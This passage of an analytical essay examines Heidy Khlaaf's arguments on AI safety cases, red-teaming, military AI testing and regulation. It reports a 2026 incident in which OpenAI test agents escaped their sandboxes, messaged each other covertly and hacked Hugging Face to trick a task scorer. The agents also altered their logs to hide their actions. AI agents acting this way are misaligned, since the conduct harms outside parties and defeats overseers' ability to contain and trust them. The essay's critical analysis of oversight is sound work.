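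This only illustrates scale and does not assign a SIL to a targeting system. Classification accuracy is the share of all cases, including easy ones, that a system labels correctly, whereas failure on demand counts only the times a protective function was needed and did not work. Real stages are also not independent, and an officer between two of them may catch a mistake.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a reasonable argument about what is safe enough, but a poor reason to drop the comparison with humans altogether, since a commander has to choose between officers with the software and officers without it. Without that comparison, Khlaaf would also lose some of her best evidence, such as the finding that soldiers recognised tanks much more reliably than Maven did.

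### Safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West think that when AI companies borrow the term "safety case", they set a limit and then declare that their own product has met it. The same authority should not do both. In a traditional safety case, someone outside the company sets the threshold first, and the developer then presents evidence that the system meets it for a stated use. The regulator grants a licence only if the argument is convincing, as Khlaaf explained in *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a 2023 submission to a US government agency. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires safety cases from makers of infusion pumps.

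Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Khlaaf and Myers West quote it, referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A drug pump maker using this approach would choose the permitted rate of overdoses in the same document that argued that the pump was safe. Another version of the safety case, the "affirmative case", was meant to show that models would not "strategically undermine our safety measures or cause large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody had defined "undermine" or "catastrophe", or said how improbable either had to be.

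The term "safety case" could easily mislead a military buyer. Defence organisations already use safety cases, so an official responsible for managing risk may assume that an AI company has done the same work for its own. But an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe does not cover how often the model mistranslates Arabic.

Others have adapted safety cases to AI with more care. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues ask developers to define the deployment setting and the unacceptable outcomes before arguing that a model is incapable of causing them, that controls would stop it, or that people can trust it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues cover general-purpose models while keeping the traditional attention to context and traceability. The UK AI Security Institute likewise ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context.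 Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that Habli's group made general arguments easier to verify, but criticize the work for lacking concrete thresholds and leaving "AI advisors" to judge whether risks are acceptable.

The companies have also revised their policies. In September 2025 DeepMind said that its safety case reviews, done before external launches, analyze how it has reduced risks to manageable levels. This is much closer to what engineers mean by a safety case, and the criticism of the older wording no longer fits it well. But DeepMind still decides what counts as manageable. A government has to set that limit, however good DeepMind's argument becomes.

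### Red-teaming

In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and how they respond. AI companies use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, then training it or adjusting its safeguards to prevent it from doing so again. Khlaaf and Myers West think the companies really want boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system extreme or unusual inputs to expose unknown failures.

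The difference matters to an army because a stress test starts from a requirement. For software that translates intercepted calls, testers would try bad phone lines, local dialects and words with two meanings, such as the Arabic word that nearly put people discussing a payment on a target list. They would then compare the error rate with the maximum the army had agreed to accept. A red team that persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb has found a real flaw, but that finding doesn't show the army how accurately the software translates calls.

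Khlaaf and Myers West call red-teaming "ill-defined" and a weak substitute for military testing. But it can be used alongside other tests instead of replacing them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2024 that AI red-teaming should be part of ordinary software testing. Khlaaf also co-authored the 2020 paper recommending that AI developers use red-teaming. A military buyer should want the results, especially since enemies will attack the model too, as long as nobody presents those results as proof that the system is fit for use.

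### Benchmarks and Task Force Lima

Military engineers group their checks under TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its safety specification, and validation means checking that it does its job without unacceptable risk where people will use it. Field testing moves from war games and simulation to exercises with live forces, and checks continue after the system enters service.

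AI developers more often report general benchmarks, which are tests meant to show what a model can do across many fields. Khlaaf and Myers West object, as Khlaaf did in 2023, that such tests are not tied to any particular use. An air force that buys a model because it scores well on puzzles doesn't know whether the model can find a missile launcher under camouflage. Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they add that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The narrower claim that unfamiliar conditions can ruin a system's accuracy, as snow did for Maven, is enough for their argument.

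Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. They say it tested capabilities instead of building on established safety practice. It ended in December 2024, when the Pentagon created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Pentagon released few details of how the new office would carry out tests.

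Khlaaf accepts that experiments differ from deployments and that an army has to try software before it can write sensible requirements for it. She told DefenseScoop that some experimental and research contracts might not need testing or risk assessment, but that the Pentagon's frontier AI projects did, because it had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges". The worry is that experimental software ends up being deployed. In March 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI were still untested.

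### Capability tests and Khlaaf's earlier advice

Developers have a good reason to test general capabilities, since they cannot list every use of a foundation model in advance and some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, come from the model itself. In her 2023 submission to the telecommunications agency, Khlaaf recommended testing capabilities before assessing risk, as her team had done with Codex, though she granted that this order "may seem counterintuitive". *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf's submission to the White House science office, gave the same advice on national security. It called a full understanding of AI capabilities the "first step" in reducing the threat, and urged government, universities and industry to invest in systematic ways of measuring them.

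Khlaaf has consistently treated testing as one part of risk assessment. In 2023 she wanted tests to be tied to an application and used as an input to a risk assessment, with legislatures and regulators helping to set the thresholds. She had already warned that without enforceable thresholds, society implicitly accepts those of people with a financial interest in AI. In 2025 she and Myers West still accepted that capability tests could be useful, but objected to governments treating them as the whole assessment.

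Her view of the capabilities themselves did change. Brown and Khlaaf described AI that lowers the skill needed for cyberattacks as "a clear risk to national security". Two years later, Khlaaf and Myers West called concerns about capabilities speculative and noted that people have always misused new technology. They also criticised the UK's AI Security Institute for its capability evaluations, although the institute was doing some of the measurement Khlaaf had asked governments to fund.

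The argument that a model's uses are unknown is much weaker when an armed force makes it. A developer may not know what its customers will do, but an armed force chooses its own uses, and the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima had explored more than 180 of them. Assessing each serious use is a lot of work, but the department already certifies aircraft one design at a time. The developer can test the model for general dangers while the military tests the application, but neither set of results can replace the other.

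### Risk forecasts for the Pentagon

In 2026 a lawsuit revealed more about what the Pentagon expects AI companies to tell it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of documents about contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and intelligence. They were also to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting dangers that their own future models might pose. The contracts described the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft".

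Khlaaf told The Intercept in September that this claim was dubious. She said the companies' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and focused on risks that suited the companies, such as an arms race and human extinction. She called self-reporting a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" when companies take over life-and-death decisions about risk. She wanted independent assessment, which she had called "an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems" in a 2025 article reposted by the AI Now Institute.

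By Starr's standard, forecasting is a proper job for experts. The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so the Pentagon should consult them. The published contract language has them advise on risk but does not let them decide how much to accept. But Khlaaf is right that the Pentagon needs a second source, because a supplier has a reason to play down faults that would lose it a sale.

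She also doubted that the companies were fit to help build safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. That is fair criticism of how they contained the models, but the break-ins also show that some of the dangers she had called speculative were real. In 2023 she and Brown had reported that language models did no better than guessing at finding flaws in programs not already discussed online, so an assessment based on that result would have been badly out of date by the time of the break-ins.

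Another document, reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), directly concerned the safeguards. It described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither had released the final version when The Intercept published its article.

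Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It might also mean removing refusals that were designed for the public and would hinder an analyst with a legitimate question about weapons. Either way, a model that rarely refuses can still give wrong answers. Khlaaf added that private companies should not set the limits on a state's conduct in war. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), similarly warned that contracts were increasingly replacing laws in governing military AI.

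The February 2026 contract that put OpenAI's models on classified networks also placed company engineers with military units to help them use the system. The Pentagon redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, although it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. The Intercept's reports mention no limit in any of the contracts on how often a model may be wrong about a target.

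## Is ordinary engineering, enforced from outside, enough to make AI safe?

By September 2026, much of the public debate about AI concerned dangers far larger than targeting errors. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry were saying AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

Khlaaf does not accept such warnings as they stand. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN that month, according to the AI Now Institute's press list. In Nature she called the extinction threat "fear-mongering" and said she worried much more about unreliable AI in places where mistakes kill people. In November she pointed WIRED to risk assessment, an existing field with rigorous standards and methods. She thinks engineers already know how to handle dangerous technology,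 but that nobody has made AI companies apply that knowledge.

### Testing a warning about extinction

In 2023 Brown and Khlaaf asked that every claim about an AI system be precise enough to be falsifiable and hold only within a stated scope. Khlaaf did not invent the demand for falsifiability to use against people who fear extinction, but the warning that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 fails this test, because it would not be disproved if everyone were alive in 2031. A flat prediction of extinction by 2030 passes, but it doesn't help a regulator today because only time can refute it.

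Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests that forecasters define the event, state their assumptions and say which observations would change the forecast. Predicting that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that everyone will die. Each step needs its own argument, and researchers can test some steps now, such as whether a model acts against its instructions or can break out of a test environment.

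Nuclear engineers similarly estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, without waiting for one to happen. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI, so Khlaaf is right to distrust the dates and percentages, but she has less reason to dismiss the intermediate steps.

The burden of proof in Khlaaf's own field also weakens her argument. A reactor's operator has to convince the regulator that the reactor is safe enough, and opponents do not have to prove that it will melt down. If AI developers had the same duty, they would have to answer a credible warning before anyone had proved it. Khlaaf could reply that nobody can answer a question as vague as "will this model end humanity?" She would be right, but questions about escape and disobedience are much more specific, and OpenAI got an answer to both in July 2026.

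### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways during training in May to reach the internet and leave each other messages. In early July their activity caused an outage in an internal service. Staff rebuilt it and resumed the tests, but by July 8 agents had regained access to both the internet and their message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained some private data. They then gained administrator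 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

An independent review found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The reviewers were METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

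The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Early accounts had said the agents broke in to steal the answers. The effort to trick the scorer was wasted because OpenAI's version did not make the check the agents were trying to get past.

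Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. It took OpenAI until July 20 to find evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

### Bad containment and bad behaviour

Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents long before they got to Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's account largely supports her. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run.

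In a similar but even simpler case at Anthropic, a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet and the company's models broke into three outside companies, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). Anthropic found out months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Khlaaf had complained in 2023 that AI systems did not follow even "rudimentary software safety and security best practices".

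The best objection to the word "ordinary" is that OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws and found a new way out within days of the repair. Fixing known flaws would not have stopped them. But security engineers have older methods that also work against unknown flaws, such as cutting the connection completely, giving each program as few permissions as possible, and making sure someone responds to alerts. Khlaaf also said only that good engineering would have kept the agents from Hugging Face's data, not that it would have stopped them from trying to reach it.

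People who worry about loss of control are more interested in why the agents tried. OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another agent paused over a similar doubt, and a third then posted a signal to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

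*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates had long expected a "warning shot" of this kind, and OpenAI used the same phrase. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

Both readings are correct, because the agents' behaviour was the hazard and the sandbox was the mitigation that failed. Similarly, if a chemical tank leaks and the basin around it is cracked, investigators record two faults, and repairing the basin does not explain the leak. Khlaaf's own method can account for both faults, since her Codex framework listed alignment among the sources of hazards.

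The incident is harder to fit into her distinction between protecting a system from attackers and protecting the world from the system, because here the system was the attacker. OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in the barriers containing them, which a failing part such as a worn valve does not do. Engineers therefore have to assess those barriers against an intelligent opponent that becomes more capable with each new model.

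Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), computer scientists who had long been sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, reach much the same conclusion in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the incident, but deny that controlling AI agents is a solved problem. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do. They also point out that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at concealing what they had done.

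The incident is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing they did suggests that they aimed to kill anyone or could have. But two months later, Khlaaf was still asking in the Guardian for concrete examples to support the alarming claims about AI. The incident was a concrete example of one step in the argument, because a model had escaped and attacked strangers without a person telling it to.

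### Can monitoring keep up?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave a broader reason for concern in Fortune (2026). She wrote that the leading companies are trying to build machines that can out-think any human, and do not know whether they will be able to steer them. If she is right, security measures that would have worked in July 2026 may not work on later models.

OpenAI's own investigation gives this worry some support. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents cheated in complex ways and exchanged unauthorised messages more and more often, and the training then reinforced the cheating. METR and Redwood found that agents also worked hard to alter the logs of their own actions to hide what they had done from the scorer.

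According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, and therefore expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging. This is the strongest reply to Khlaaf, because OpenAI's repairs depend partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and the company said after the incident that it was putting much more computing power into this monitoring. If the researchers are right, OpenAI is relying more heavily on a safeguard that will become less dependable. The July incident is not evidence that this has happened yet, since investigators learned much of what the agents were doing by reading their reasoning afterwards.

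Khlaaf could answer that good containment does not require anyone to read a model's reasoning, because a computer with no outside connection stays disconnected whatever that reasoning is. Isolation works for a laboratory test, but a company cannot sell an agent with no access to anything. Customers buy agents to read their email, change their code and run their systems, and each permission makes the agent more useful and harder to contain.

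In 2026 Boyan Milanov and Khlaaf showed for the AI Now Institute that when people use popular AI agents to check untrusted software, attackers can turn the agents against them. They advised against using agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. This makes Khlaaf's position stricter than her remarks about fear-mongering suggest. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, as they do in nuclear power, they would not be allowed to deploy an agent in these areas that nobody can reliably monitor, and people worried about loss of control want the same restriction.

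### What language models can find

Khlaaf is sceptical about extinction partly because she is sceptical about what AI can do, and some of her statements about AI's abilities look weaker now than when she made them. The clearest example is from 2023, when Brown and Khlaaf reported that language models did no better than guessing at finding unfamiliar software flaws, and concluded that the models' apparent skill was probably memorisation.

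This may well have been accurate for the models of early 2023, but they were wrong to extend it to the technology as a whole. They called generative models "ultimately poorly suited" to finding flaws, especially new ones, because programming languages differ from the human languages such models were built for. They expected more from AI scanners that represent a program as a graph, and urged the US government to fund that work more aggressively.

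In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did much better than guessing when they found and used several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure and in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Kapoor and Narayanan think agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, though they say security practitioners have mostly not treated the incident as a milestone for AI.

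Khlaaf's two military papers make the broader claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The same flaws are a good test of this claim, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet described.

A defender of Khlaaf could say that these attacks lie within the training data, since the models had probably read a lot about hacking and combined methods they already knew. But human hackers do that too. If an attack through an unknown flaw counts as inside the training data, a new weapon might too, and the claim would no longer rule out anything people fear. It would also be very hard to falsify, which is Khlaaf's own complaint about predictions of extinction.

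Khlaaf's case for dismissing capability risks as speculative depends on the old view that models can only repeat what they have memorised. Such a model would not find new ways to break into other people's computers, and would probably not get past a competent monitor. Models can now find new ways to break in, so she needs another reason to set these risks aside.

Her case against unreliable AI in war does not depend on that view. Anyone can run an attack on a computer to see whether it works, so a model can fail a thousand times with little harm and still find a way in. An officer who receives a target list has no similar way to test whether a name on it is wrong. The same model can therefore be very good at finding software flaws and unfit for targeting. Kapoor and Narayanan call this unevenness "jaggedness", and admit that underestimating it led them to underestimate how quickly AI would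 improve at cybersecurity.

Khlaaf's arguments about automation bias, traceability and who should set the limits also don't depend on AI being weak. Her case for outside oversight is stronger if AI is powerful, because a company's mistakes can then do more damage to people who never bought its products.

### From sector rules to penalties for companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Khlaaf opposed such a general licence in both of her submissions to the government that year. She argued that AI systems have no unique software components, so licensing them would heavily impede software as a whole. She wanted AI in hospitals to meet medical rules and AI in aircraft to meet aviation rules, with new regulation only where AI causes new kinds of harm, such as discrimination by face-recognition systems.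 She thought full safety-critical procedures would be too rigorous for everyday uses.

Khlaaf's sector rules were still demanding. She wanted independent audits. To answer the complaint that they would hold back innovation, she cited the safety engineering principle ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. She noted that AI developers had published no evidence of what accountability would cost them, so nobody could tell whether it was too expensive.

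In October 2023 Khlaaf wrote in TIME about regulating AI the way governments regulate nuclear energy. This need not conflict with her opposition to a general licence, because a nuclear regulator licenses a particular plant after examining the argument that it is safe, whereas Altman's agency would have licensed a model before anyone had said what it was for.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the sector approach. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal research model mainly responsible, so no hospital or airline was using it and no sector's regulator had a reason to inspect it. Constantin reported that Europe's AI rules might not cover it either. Khlaaf's exception for new kinds of harm could include the testing of powerful agents, but her examples in 2023 were about bias. To inspect such a model, a regulator would need authority over the developer, whether or not the developer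 had sold anything.

Khlaaf's September 2026 article in Nature, *Why AI companies can’t be trusted to self-regulate*, called for the "independent oversight and meaningful penalties" that apply in high-risk industries from aviation to banking. A week earlier, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), OpenAI had said that the biggest AI companies were working on their own standards body. Khlaaf's emphasis on penalties is new, as is her focus on AI companies as an industry rather than on the sectors that use their products. She has distrusted companies that judge themselves, and insisted on independent checks, since 2023. Her call for oversight does not necessarily mean she has changed her mind about a general licence for models, because companies can be overseen without one.

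Large fines could also discourage companies from disclosing their failures. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Aviation deals with this problem by requiring accident reports and giving some protection to people who report their own lesser mistakes, and an AI regulator would probably need to do both.

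Others want outside checks without a powerful agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed private organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Khlaaf is closer to this idea than her criticism of the industry might suggest. When the government asked in 2023 how AI vendors and their customers should handle audits, she referred it to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

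The bill would provide the independent checks Khlaaf wants, but she also wants legislatures and regulators to help set the limits. Freedman and Hadfield do not explain who would decide which limits are acceptable. If each company sets its own limits in its framework, a verifier can tell the public whether the company has stayed within them, but someone still has to decide whether they are strict enough.
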